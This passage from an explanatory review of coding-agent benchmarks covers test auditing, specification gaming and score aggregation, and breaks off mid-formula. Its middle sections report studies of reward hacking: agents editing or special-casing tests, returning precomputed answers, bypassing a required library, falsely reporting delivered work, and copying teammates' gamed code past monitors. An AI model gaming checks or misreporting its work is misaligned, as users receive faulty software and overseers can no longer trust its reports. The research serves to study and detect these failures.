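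A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues applied the same method to 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark on which the best agent had scored 45.89%. The new tests caught at least one faulty patch in 65% of these tasks, compared with 50% in SWE-bench Verified.

### Auditing each passing run

Yu and colleagues wrote their tests without looking at the agents' patches, so they had to anticipate the mistakes. *TestJack*, from October 2026, describes an audit that examines each piece of work that passes and writes tests for suspected faults.

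An auditing agent based on GPT-5.5 first prepares three copies of the project: one with the work under audit, one with the reference solution, and one with neither. Any benchmark test that passes on the third copy cannot show whether the work fixes the problem, because it passes without a fix.

The auditor then divides the instruction into separate requirements and notes which ones the benchmark's tests cover. It reads the work with this list in hand, paying particular attention to code that the tests never run. For each suspected fault it writes a new test, which counts only if it meets three conditions:

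- It checks something that the instruction requires.
- The reference solution passes it.
- The work under audit fails it.

A second model reviews the new tests and rejects any that check for behaviour the instruction doesn't request. If at least one test survives, the audit refutes the run, which then no longer counts as a pass.

The first two conditions guard against different errors. If a model writes tests from the instruction alone, they may check for the wrong result, and running the reference solution exposes many such mistakes. Tests written from the reference solution alone may require details that the developer chose freely, such as the limit of 42 characters.

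The audit covered 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks and refuted 1,545 of them, or 34.4%. Over all 8,862 runs, including those that had failed the original tests, the pass rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

| Benchmark | Passing runs | Refuted | Pass rate before | Pass rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% | 80.5% | 74.4% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% | 64.7% | 52.9% |
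| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% | 51.4% | 36.4% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% | 45.7% | 25.8% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% | 35.4% | 16.5% |

The overall figure mostly reflects DeepSWE, which accounts for 80% of the refuted runs. DeepSWE has 113 newly written programming tasks, and its tests are designed to accept any correct solution, so the high rate is surprising. It may be high because the tasks are large and have many requirements, and a run fails the audit if it violates any of them. The SWE-Marathon figure comes from only two tasks, so it is weak evidence by itself.

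On SWE-bench Verified, this audit refuted 7.6% of passing patches, while Yu and colleagues rejected 19.78%. The audit covered only runs by GPT-5.6-Sol, a newer model that probably makes fewer mistakes. It also accepted only tests that could be traced to the instruction, while some of the tests by Yu and colleagues may still require details of the reference solution. Running both methods on the same patches would show how much each difference contributes to the gap. Until then, the share of false passes on this benchmark remains uncertain.

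The audit also depends on the reference solution being correct. If the colleague in the payment example writes a reference solution that charges customers twice, that solution will fail any test for double charges. The audit will then discard the test, and modules with the same fault will pass.

### Requirements that most models skip

A run that violates a stated requirement has clearly failed. *TestJack* uses other models' behavior to decide whether an agent could have inferred an implicit requirement.

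For each implicit requirement, the audit counts the models that had at least one passing run on the task. A model counts as skipping the requirement if most of its passing runs fail the new test. If more than half of these models skip it, the audit classifies the requirement as ambiguous, attributes the problem to the instruction, and does not hold the violation against the runs. If half or fewer skip it, the audit treats the requirement as one an agent could have inferred and marks the runs that violate it as refuted.

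By this rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE instructions were underspecified. One of these tasks involves a program that monitors websites and reports that a site has recovered after a set number of successful checks. The report includes a count of those checks. With the number set at two, all seven passing runs reported two, but the reference solution resets the count first and reports zero. Excusing the runs was right because the instruction allows either count, and one more sentence would have specified which was required.

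The rule can also excuse a failure that most of the models share. Suppose six agents are asked to "pay again", and four write modules that charge customers twice. The audit would classify the requirement to charge only once as ambiguous and excuse all four, even though the request logs showed that most of the payments had gone through. If two better models joined the comparison and avoided the double charge, exactly half of the eight would skip the requirement. The audit would now reject the same four modules, although neither the code nor the instruction had changed.

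A rule that treats widely missed requirements as impossible to infer could often excuse avoidable failures. It would probably excuse many in TiGanEval, where agents could have discovered every requirement but most first submissions missed at least one. *TestJack* acknowledges this problem. Models may recognise a requirement and still skip it, because their training rewarded them only for passing tests or because the harness instructions called for small changes. They may also all misread an instruction in the same way.

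The rule is better suited to comparing agents than to protecting users. An agent shouldn't lose its place on a leaderboard for missing a requirement that no other agent guessed, but a customer who pays twice isn't helped by the fact that most models make the same mistake. Checking the project for evidence of the requirement would be fairer, but it would take more work than counting the models that skip it. The rule tends to excuse runs, which makes the audit's estimate of false passes more conservative.

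### Stronger tests or separate audits

Adding tests in advance is the cheapest remedy. Yu and colleagues spent about $2.50 per task, and the tests can be reused for every new agent. Agents' scores are comparable because they all face the same tests. But the tests catch only mistakes that somebody anticipated. *TestJack* applied the method of Yu and colleagues to DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, and the added tests caught only 9.9% of the runs that the full audit had refuted. That comparison used the full audit as the standard, which favours methods similar to the audit.

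Auditing every run finds more faults but costs more. A cheaper version audits up to three runs per task and tries the resulting tests on all the others. It found 72.4% of the runs that the full audit had refuted, for 15.4% of the cost. Judging by the published savings, the full audit costs roughly nine dollars per run on the same three benchmarks.

However, more than half of the runs that the cheaper version rejected had passed the full audit. *TestJack* attributes this mainly to underspecified instructions, since a test that is fair to one solution can be unfair to another based on a different reading of the instructions. The full audit may also have missed some real faults because it examined each run separately. An audited score therefore depends on how the auditor searches for faults as well as how good the agent is.

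### Human review

People can judge what tests rarely cover, such as whether the code is readable and fits the project. But human review is slow and can be inconsistent. In METR's study, maintainers rejected about a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted.

Reviewers also let faults through. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) examines changes in which agents reorganised code without meaning to alter what it does. Maintainers merged 73.5% of them. Many of the merged changes introduced new Pylint warnings, often while removing old ones. Some introduced warnings from Bandit, which looks for security faults, and the maintainers merged them without visible discussion of security.

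*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) studies agents' attempts to make software faster or more efficient. Only one fix in nine included a test of the promised improvement, and those that did were no more likely to be merged. A merge is therefore weak evidence that the code does what its author promised. METR's maintainers were paid to review carefully, so their judgements are probably more reliable than an ordinary merge.

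Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, created the FrontierCode benchmark to make human judgement reusable. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote down what would make a patch acceptable in their own project, and each task took about 40 hours of work. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the grader weights these criteria differently, and that a patch scores zero if it fails any criterion marked as essential.

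Judging every patch for a task by the same written criteria, instead of one reviewer's opinion on the day, addresses part of the problem in METR's study. Cognition reports 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro. But each task takes 40 hours, so 100 tasks take 4,000 hours, and the criteria still cover only what the maintainers thought to write down.

### Formal proofs

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that no number of tests can rule out every fault, and that benchmarks should also require proofs. In their proposal, each task comes with a formal specification, a mathematical statement of what the program must do. The agent submits a program and a proof that it meets the specification for every possible input, which a proof checker such as Lean verifies automatically.

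A fault in SymPy shows how tests can pass incorrect code. One of SymPy's functions lists the derangements of a sequence, which are the rearrangements that leave no item in its original place. The function compared each rearrangement with a sorted copy of the sequence instead of the sequence itself. The two are the same when the sequence is already in order, and the project's tests didn't reveal the fault. But given the sequence (1, 0), the function accepted (1, 0) as a derangement, although neither number had moved.

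A one-sentence specification separates the faulty function from the corrected one. It requires that every item has moved in any rearrangement the function accepts. But a useless function that rejects every rearrangement would also meet this specification. Amrollahi and colleagues left it incomplete on purpose, because they wanted to capture only the original fault. A grader would also need to require that the function accept every rearrangement in which all the items have moved, and somebody would have to notice that this requirement was missing.

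They wrote such specifications for six real faults, chosen from about twenty attempts, so the examples don't show how much of SWE-bench the method could cover. Programs that have many files, store data or do several things at once are harder to describe formally.

Amrollahi and colleagues also asked two models to write small programs and prove them correct. On Verina, a set of 189 tasks with formal specifications, Claude Opus 4.6 proved 15.3% of its programs correct and GPT-5.1 proved 18.5%. Another 59.8% of Claude's programs and 53.4% of GPT-5.1's passed the tests, but the models could not prove them correct or incorrect. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of these programs were probably correct, so the experiment measures how well the models write proofs, not how often tests pass faulty code. Both models are old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can prove.

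Even with a perfect prover, someone would still have to state the requirement. An agent could prove that its payment module charges again for every order that timed out, exactly as the user asked, and customers would still pay twice. The specification has to require that the shop charge for each order only once. It also has to allow for payments that succeed without a confirmation, because a proof that assumes every successful payment is confirmed would miss the same case that the colleague's tests missed.

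## Specification gaming in coding agents

A key-value store is a simple database that saves each value under a key and returns it on request. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had a group of agents write, test and revise such databases to make them as fast as possible. After about 12 rounds without progress, the speed suddenly jumped, and a surprised reviewer read the code. An agent had made the database about six times faster by no longer storing the values. The benchmark calculated each test value from its key and a short seed, so the database kept only the 16-byte seeds and recalculated the values on request. It returned the correct value every time and passed its tests, but it could not have stored a customer's own data, which cannot be recalculated from a seed.

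### The requirement gap and the model gap

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal et al., 2026), a later paper by several of the same UC Berkeley researchers, uses this case to explain how software can pass every check and still fail its users. It distinguishes two gaps. The requirement gap, like the specification gap in TiGanEval, is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written that the database must keep whatever values its clients supply, because it seemed too obvious to mention. The model gap is the difference between the conditions the tests assume and the conditions of real use. ("Model" here means a description of the conditions of use, not a language model.) The tests assumed predictable values, but real data is arbitrary.

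Fixing only the specification or only the tests leaves the other problem in place. If the developers write down the storage requirement but keep the predictable test values, the faulty database will still pass. Unpredictable values would expose this particular trick, but the requirement would still be unwritten, and the next version might violate it in some other way. The payment example has both problems too, because the rule against double charges is unwritten and the bank's confirmation always arrives in the tests.

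Whether a shortcut defeats the purpose of a task can depend on facts that the agent doesn't have. In another run, the keys in the test data were closely spaced whole numbers, and the agent used each key directly as a storage address. This was very fast but would have failed with ordinary keys such as names. Liu, Krentsel and colleagues counted it as a hack, but noted that the same design would be a legitimate optimisation for a customer whose keys were like those in the test data.

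### Definition and history

Specification gaming, also called reward hacking, means satisfying the check or the letter of a task while defeating its purpose. The term "reward hacking" comes from reinforcement learning, where a model may learn an unintended way to earn its rewards. The problem is much older than language models. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, describe a 1998 experiment in which a program evolved a controller for landing aircraft. The controller applied a force so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded it as zero, which earned a perfect score.

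*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) made reward hacking one of the field's standard research problems. A typical example is a cleaning robot that is rewarded for each bit of dust it collects, so it tips dirt onto the floor to sweep it up again. *Specification Gaming* (Krakovna et al., 2020), from DeepMind, collected dozens of real cases and helped spread the term "specification gaming".

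Skalse and colleagues (2022) then stated formally when gaming is possible. Let J(a) be the true value of a behaviour a, and P(a) its score under a proxy, a measure that stands in for the true value. The proxy is hackable if there are two behaviours, a and b, for which

P(a) < P(b) and J(a) > J(b).

The colleague's payment tests meet this condition. A module that charges some customers twice passes every test, while one that charges for each order once fails a test because its file has the wrong name. The worse module therefore scores higher.

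Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent can vary its behaviour freely, including by choosing at random between actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true objective does, or if either the proxy or the true objective gives every behaviour the same value. Roughly, this is because when two objectives differ at all in direction, some small change in behaviour will raise one and lower the other. Other unhackable proxies can exist if the agent has only a limited set of behaviours to choose from. The theorem is about whether a grader can be gamed, so it doesn't establish that any particular agent has gamed one.

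### Telling gaming from honest failure

A module that charges customers twice and passes the tests could have come about in several ways.

| Explanation | What happened |
|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | The agent took a timeout to mean that the payment had failed |
| Incomplete work | The agent found the lost confirmations in the logs but never wrote code to handle them |
| Specification gaming | The agent wrote code that recognises the simulated payments and returns the results the tests expect |

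Weak tests accept all of this work, but they are a flaw in the grader, not an action by the agent. Agents also do not always exploit a weakness. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes a task whose environment included a file of expected answers, which a program could have returned. The agent wrote a genuine solution without opening the file.

Researchers disagree about whether gaming requires intent. Krentsel and colleagues argue that it does not, and count a program as gaming if a process of repeated improvement selected it because a gap in the evaluation raised its score. Suppose a program fails when two operations run at the same moment, and the tests never try this. The fault is an ordinary bug if it was accidental, but it is gaming if the agent removed the program's safeguards to make it faster and kept the change because the score went up.

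*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard than the Berkeley definition. It calls a pass "unearned" if the work does not solve the task, but counts it as a violation only if the record shows that the agent deliberately used a way around the task and that this affected the grade. This standard is fairer to the agent, while the Berkeley definition is more useful to a developer who needs to know whether the software works. Intent is also hard to establish. When two of the researchers independently sorted 39 runs into legitimate passes, unearned passes and violations, they agreed on 31.

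### SpecBench

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) avoids the question of intent by measuring results. It has 30 tasks in which an agent builds a complete system, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests that each check one feature. Hidden tests then combine the features. For a database, the visible tests check separately whether it can join tables, group rows and filter the groups, while a hidden test does all three in one query. The specification states that users will combine features, and the reference solution passes both sets of tests.

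The measure, which Zhao and colleagues call the reward hacking gap, is the difference between the two pass rates:

gap = visible pass rate − hidden pass rate.

The hidden tests distinguished good work from bad much better than the visible tests, nearly all of which the agents passed. For Claude Code running on Claude Opus 4.6, the gap between visible and hidden test scores was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the method used to organise repeated attempts.

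The gap was larger on larger systems. According to the paper's abstract, it grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in the amount of code. In the body of the paper, the figure is 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, the level that only one run in ten exceeds, so it describes growth in the worst runs rather than the typical one. System size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small systems have features that interact in difficult ways, and some large ones divide neatly into parts.

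One run contains a clear case of gaming. The task was to build a compiler that translates C programs into a form the computer can run. The agent worked out the visible tests' results in advance and delivered a 2,900-line table of answers, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier version from the same run was a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run chose the table because it had the higher visible score. If the hidden tests stand for the true objective, these two versions match the pair that Skalse and colleagues describe.

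### Does the gap measure gaming?

Most of the gaps between visible and hidden test scores in SpecBench do not come from deliberate exploits, which Zhao and colleagues found to be rare when they classified the results. In one database run, the agent wrote separate code for each kind of query, and the parts could not pass information to one another. The code passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues write that the agent was not deliberately gaming the tests.

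Passing the visible tests but failing the hidden ones has been called gaming because the hidden tests add no new requirements, so a program that met the specification would pass both sets. Failing the hidden tests does show that the program is faulty, but an honest programmer can also write features that work separately but not in combination. Tests that combine features are harder to pass. If each feature works 97% of the time, independently of the others, a test that needs three of them will pass only 0.97³ = 91% of the time, a gap of six points without any gaming.

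Outside the SpecBench experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 had built a compiler under human supervision, using a different collection of more than 900 test programs. Nobody had developed this compiler against SpecBench's tests, so it could not have gamed them. It still passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Almost all the failures came from invalid programs that a compiler should reject, which its original tests lacked. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that reward hacking also occurs in supervised work. The result better supports the conclusion that their measure detects blind spots in testing whether or not anyone exploits them.

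Giving agents the missing information had mixed effects. When Zhao and colleagues added combined tests to the visible set, the gap on the SQL database task fell from 35 points to nine, so the agent could evidently do the work once the tests checked for it. On the compiler task the gap grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed, which suggests that those combinations were inherently difficult. A useful control would be to have agents build the same systems without any visible tests, because gaming could not explain the gap if it were just as large under those conditions.

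The measure is still useful because it shows how far a good result on the tests a developer can see overstates the system's quality, but it shouldn't be read as the share of work in which an agent cheated.

### When the tests replace the request

The agents in SpecBench always have the visible tests. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compared agents that had tests with agents that did not. The task was to rebuild a web table, with features such as sorting and selecting rows, in a different programming framework. The written instruction required a library of components that other developers could use in their own applications, and explicitly ruled out a single demonstration page.

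The grader had 222 tests, which operated the table in a browser as a user would. Agents could not read the tests, but in two of the three conditions they could run them and see which failed. The prompt for one of these two conditions described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal", and the prompt for the other omitted that reminder. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each made three attempts per condition, for a total of 18.

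A browser cannot display a library on its own, so the tests needed a demonstration page that used it. An agent could therefore put the working code in the page and leave the library unused. To detect this, Ma and colleagues checked whether four functions of the interactive table (selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation) ran in the library or in the page. Each row of the results table covers these four functions in three attempts, for a total of 12.

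| Model | Access to the tests | Scores out of 222 | Functions that bypassed the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None | 165, 177, 189 | 0 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, with the reminder | 222, 222, 222 | 0 of 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes, without the reminder | 222, 222, 222 | 4 of 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | None | 148, 166, 173 | 0 of 12 |
| GPT-5.5 | Yes, with the reminder | 161, 221, 222 | 6 of 12 |
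| GPT-5.5 | Yes, without the reminder | 221, 221, 222 | 10 of 12 |

Of the 20 functions that bypassed the library, 12 had library code that nothing used, and eight had no working library code. To confirm that the code for those 12 was unused, Ma and colleagues disabled it and ran the tests again, and none of the scores changed. In one GPT-5.5 attempt, all 29 resizing tests still passed because the demonstration page contained its own copy of the code. In a Claude attempt whose page did use the library, disabling the library code made 12 of the 29 tests fail.

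All 18 attempts had the same written requirement for a reusable library. The six attempts without access to the tests all met it. The agent ran the tests in 11 attempts, and in seven of those it bypassed the library for at least one function. In the remaining attempt, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. It scored 161 and delivered a properly connected library. When tests were available, whether a requirement was tested evidently mattered more to the agents than whether it was stated.

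This experiment was small, with only one task, and the two models differed considerably. Claude kept its library fully in use in four of six attempts with the tests, but even then it stopped writing its own tests and packaging the library for others. Agents given the tests also received a working display of the original table, so the tests were not the only difference.

The grader's design also contributed. Ma and colleagues scored the attempts made without tests by writing their own demonstration pages that used the agents' libraries. If they had graded every attempt this way, an agent could not have earned points for code in its own page.

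Ma and colleagues distinguish this behaviour from reward hacking because the tests were sound, and a correct library would have passed them all. Krentsel and colleagues would probably agree, since they treat a grader's failure to enforce a written requirement as a separate "evaluation gap". But the user asked for a library and got a page that only looked as if it used one, so the work defeated the purpose even though it passed the check. In one case, GPT-5.5 reported that it had delivered the components when the whole program was a single 1,758-line file with no library. The report was false whether the agent was misrepresenting its work or had lost track of the request.

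### ImpossibleBench

The clearest way to detect gaming is to give agents tasks they cannot pass honestly. Zhong and colleagues changed the tests in existing programming tasks to contradict the written specification. In one version of each task, a single test requires a wrong result, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In another, two tests require different results for the same input. The agent's instructions are to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that is wrong. An agent that passes has therefore broken the instructions, so the ideal score is zero.

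The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter ones from LiveCodeBench, each in one version with a single wrong test and another with contradictory tests. GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong test. Some agents edited the tests despite the instruction. Others left them alone but wrote code that treated the test cases differently from all other input.

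Small changes to the setting had large effects:

- **Wording.** On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strict one. On SWE-bench, the strict prompt only reduced it from 66% to 54%.
- **A way out.** When agents could end the task by flagging it for a person, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
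- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests brought gaming close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Making the tests read-only prevented editing but not special treatment of the test cases.

A pass proves that the agent departed from the specification, but does not always prove that it did so intentionally. In one task, the specification required a program to stop preferring an outdated setting, but the altered test passed only if the program still preferred it. Claude Opus 4.1 kept the old behaviour and explained that this preserved compatibility with older software. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had invented an excuse or misread the task. A second model, used as a monitor to detect cheating, accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on the short problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

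The benchmark also includes test files that don't run because the alterations broke them. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the SWE-bench tasks, excluded 54 of the 348 tasks with one wrong test and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests for this reason. The original quality check missed these files because it required the correct solution to fail the altered tests, and every solution fails when the test file doesn't run. An agent could hardly pass such a file without editing it, so the faulty tasks probably made the published rates somewhat too low.

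ImpossibleBench (Zhong et al.) found that stronger models generally gamed more, while SpecBench (Zhao et al.) found that stronger models had smaller gaps. This apparent disagreement makes sense if the SpecBench gap consists largely of honest failures, which become rarer as models improve. Stronger models would still game ImpossibleBench more, because getting past an impossible test takes skill.

### Results for models from 2026

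In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave newer models programming problems that included a faulty test and a rule against gaming it. 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule when working alone. When agents saw an added sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 out of 68 gamed the test, compared with four out of 68 in a similar group that did not see it. The sentence only described how the grading worked, but the agents may have inferred that they were allowed to break the rule.

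Examples from other agents had an even stronger influence. When Luna agents could see one accepted piece of gamed code from a teammate, 96% gamed the test as well. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 gamed submissions, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still broke the rule. By contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it was shown a teammate's accepted code. The experiments cover only programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most of them Vaid planted the first example, so they do not show how often gaming begins by itself in real teams.

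Agents also take shortcuts when an honest solution is possible. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, such as test data that overlaps with the training data. Judge models classified between 20.8% (Kimi K2.5) and 76.1% (Claude Opus 4.6) of final solutions as reward hacking. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points on average. Some of these cases may be oversights, since an agent can benefit from overlapping data without noticing it.

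To find specification gaming in an existing benchmark, researchers have to look through the records of passing runs. Luo and colleagues at Scale AI did this for 3,810 runs on five benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, they compared models on tasks that all of them had passed, and counted a task against a model if any of its passing runs contained a violation. The share of tasks with a violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then dropped to 11% for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Many of the violations involved finding the reference solution in the project's version history, which the benchmark's makers had left accessible.

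The drop in violations from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is probably real, but its cause is unclear. A model that stops gaming may fail the task instead, which removes that task from the comparison. This explains little of the drop, however, because Fable 5 had violations in 24 of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. The runs also used different settings, including different internet access. Benchmark makers cannot rely on blocking each route to gaming as they discover it. In one repair that Luo and colleagues tested, the protected information was still accessible by another path.

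How evaluators count gamed runs can affect results more than differences between models do. METR estimates the task length, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which a model's success rate falls to a set level such as 50%. The Decoder reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. METR considers none of these figures a reliable measure of what the model can do.

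## Combining results into a single score

Every published score depends on decisions about what to count, as METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol do. A grader turns separate checks into one result for each attempt at a task, and a benchmark's developers turn those results into a pass rate. Some organisations then combine scores from several benchmarks into a composite index, with one number per model. Each calculation loses some information about which requirements the agent missed.

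### From checks to a task result

Suppose a task has n requirements, and rᵢ is 1 if the work meets requirement i and 0 if it does not. A grader can score the attempt in two ways:

- all-or-nothing score = r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ
- fraction met = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

Liu and colleagues report both scores for TiGanEval, where each task has five requirements. The table gives the results for Kimi-K3's first submissions. The last row shows p⁵, the pass rate the model would have if it met each requirement independently with the same probability p.

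| Kimi-K3 | Full instruction | Partial instruction | Drop | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 92.2% | 68.8% | 23.4 points | 75% |
| Tasks passed | 75.0% | 21.9% | 53.1 points | 29% |
| Tasks passed if requirements were independent | 67% | 15% | 51 points | 23% |

The first two rows describe the same work, but the drop is 23 points when counted in requirements and 53 when counted in tasks, and either figure could be truthfully reported. Most of the difference comes from multiplying five probabilities. The actual pass rates are somewhat higher than they would be if misses were independent, because Kimi-K3's misses were concentrated in certain tasks, and missing two requirements in one task fails only that task.

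*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) applies the all-or-nothing rule to everyday work. Its 100 tasks are based on the largest groups of similar requests among about 10.5 million real ones. Each task gives the agent a realistic collection of files, some outdated or contradictory. A judging model checks the work in 90 of the tasks against five to 13 criteria, and automatic tests check the other ten.

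In one task, the agent must choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at. It must also name the files that settled the budget and timing. The agent chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts, but only 220 attempts (26%) met all nine criteria. Another 518 failed only because the agent did not name the required files. Without that requirement, the pass rate would have been 87%.

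These agents missed a stated requirement, since the user had asked for the sources. Still, someone who only wanted to know where to eat would be happy with most of the failed attempts. A payment module that meets four out of five requirements but charges customers twice would satisfy nobody. The all-or-nothing rule scores both cases as failures, while the fraction of requirements met makes both look nearly successful.

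Omissions like this were common across the benchmark. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that 51% of failures in the first version of the study involved missing information, and that in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it.

The number of criteria also affects the score. An agent that meets each criterion 94% of the time, independently of the others, will pass 73% of tasks with five criteria but only 45% of tasks with 13. Adding criteria can therefore make a benchmark harder to pass even if each new one is as easy to meet as the old ones. FrontierCode reduces this effect by giving work a zero only if it fails an essential criterion, but somebody has to decide which criteria are essential.

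### From attempts to a pass rate

The basic pass rate, pass@1, is the agent's chance of passing a task in one attempt, averaged over all tasks. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent passed a task in c of m recorded runs, the estimates for that task are

- pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
- pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

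where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's figure is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

Suppose an agent passes a task in three of five runs. The five runs form ten pairs. Three pairs contain two successes, six contain one, and one contains none. For this task, pass@1 is 60%, pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%.

In *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* (Koc, 2026), the highest-scoring model, GPT-6 Astra, had a pass@1 of 62.5%, a pass@3 of 75.1% and a pass^3 of 48.8%. If each attempt at every task had a 62.5% chance of passing, pass@3 would have been about 95% and pass^3 about 24%. The actual figures are much closer together because the model consistently passed or consistently failed most tasks. On about 26% of tasks, its three attempts had mixed results. Some of that variation may come from the judging model, which graded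 each attempt only once.

These rates are easy to confuse. Rubio-Licht writes that GPT-6 Astra had 75% accuracy in one test and 49% after two repetitions, as if its accuracy had dropped with repetition, but both figures describe the same sets of three attempts.

Pass@k suits work in which someone can easily recognise a good attempt and discard the others. This is a strong assumption when requirements are implicit. If two of three payment modules charge customers twice, a user who does not know about the problem cannot pick out the third. Pass^k is more relevant for an agent that repeats the same job unsupervised, because every failure then has consequences.

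Many published scores come from a single run of each task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested how reliable such scores are by running three models in two harnesses on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They used two settings of temperature, which controls how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words, and ran each of the 12 resulting configurations ten times, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

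Within one configuration, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation persisted at temperature zero, where the model should in theory always choose the same words. Small differences in how computers do the calculations can still change a word, which can affect everything that follows.

In one Django task, two runs at temperature zero were identical for the first 93 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). One run then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent looked in a single file and later inserted its code in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

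DeepSWE-preview, a coding model that shares its name with the DeepSWE benchmark, scored 34.4% on pass@1, 52.9% on pass@5 and 15.5% on pass^5. The same model could appear to solve more than half of the tasks or less than a sixth, depending on which rate a developer published.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs each agent needs for a fair comparison. Their figures agree with the standard formula for comparing two averages,

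n ≈ 15.7 × (s / d)²,

where s is the standard deviation between runs and d is the difference to be detected. The factor 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level. With their median standard deviation of 1.5 points, a two-point difference requires nine runs per agent and a one-point difference requires 36.

The three models are open models from 2025, so current models may vary by a different amount. Repeating runs also reduces only the error that comes from variation between runs. If a test requires the file name retry.py and the instruction does not mention it, an agent that prefers another name may fail all 36 times. The average will then precisely measure the agent's choice of file name instead of its ability to do the task.

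### From benchmarks to an index

The simplest composite index is a weighted average. If an agent scores sᵢ on benchmark i, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, then

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ.

Suppose one agent scores 80% on programming and 50% on everyday tasks, while another scores 60% and 68%. With equal weights, the first agent leads 65% to 64%. If programming counts for less than about 47% of the combined score, the second agent leads.

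ShellBench's main ranking averages each model's results over five harnesses with equal weight. GPT-6 Astra leads this ranking with 62.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 61.9% and GPT-6.1 Sol with 61.4%. But Astra leads only in Pi and Codex, while Fable 5.2 leads in Hermes and Claude Code, and Sol leads in OpenClaw. Someone who uses only Claude Code would get 63.0% from Fable 5.2 and 55.4% from Astra. Among the five best models, the median spread was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 points between harnesses, so the choice of harness mattered about as much as the choice of model.

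Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, tested how weights affect rankings on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six benchmarks for 4,576 language models, not agents. In 10,000 trials with random weights, the model that led under equal weights lost first place 38% of the time, and 23 models came first at least once. The leader changed in 12% of trials when the random weights were close to equal and in 63% when they were very unequal. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st on MATH, the leaderboard's mathematics benchmark.

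Equal weights are not neutral if some benchmarks measure nearly the same thing. Two of the six, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96. Averaging the six scores therefore gave double weight to whatever those two have in common. To measure such overlap, Sha and Zhao split the differences between models into independent components and calculate

effective dimensions = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²),

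where λᵢ is component i's share of the total variation. The result is 1 if a single component explains everything and 6 if six components contribute equally. For this leaderboard it was 1.7.

An average also requires every model to have taken the same tests, which is often not the case. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoid this by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. Their formula is

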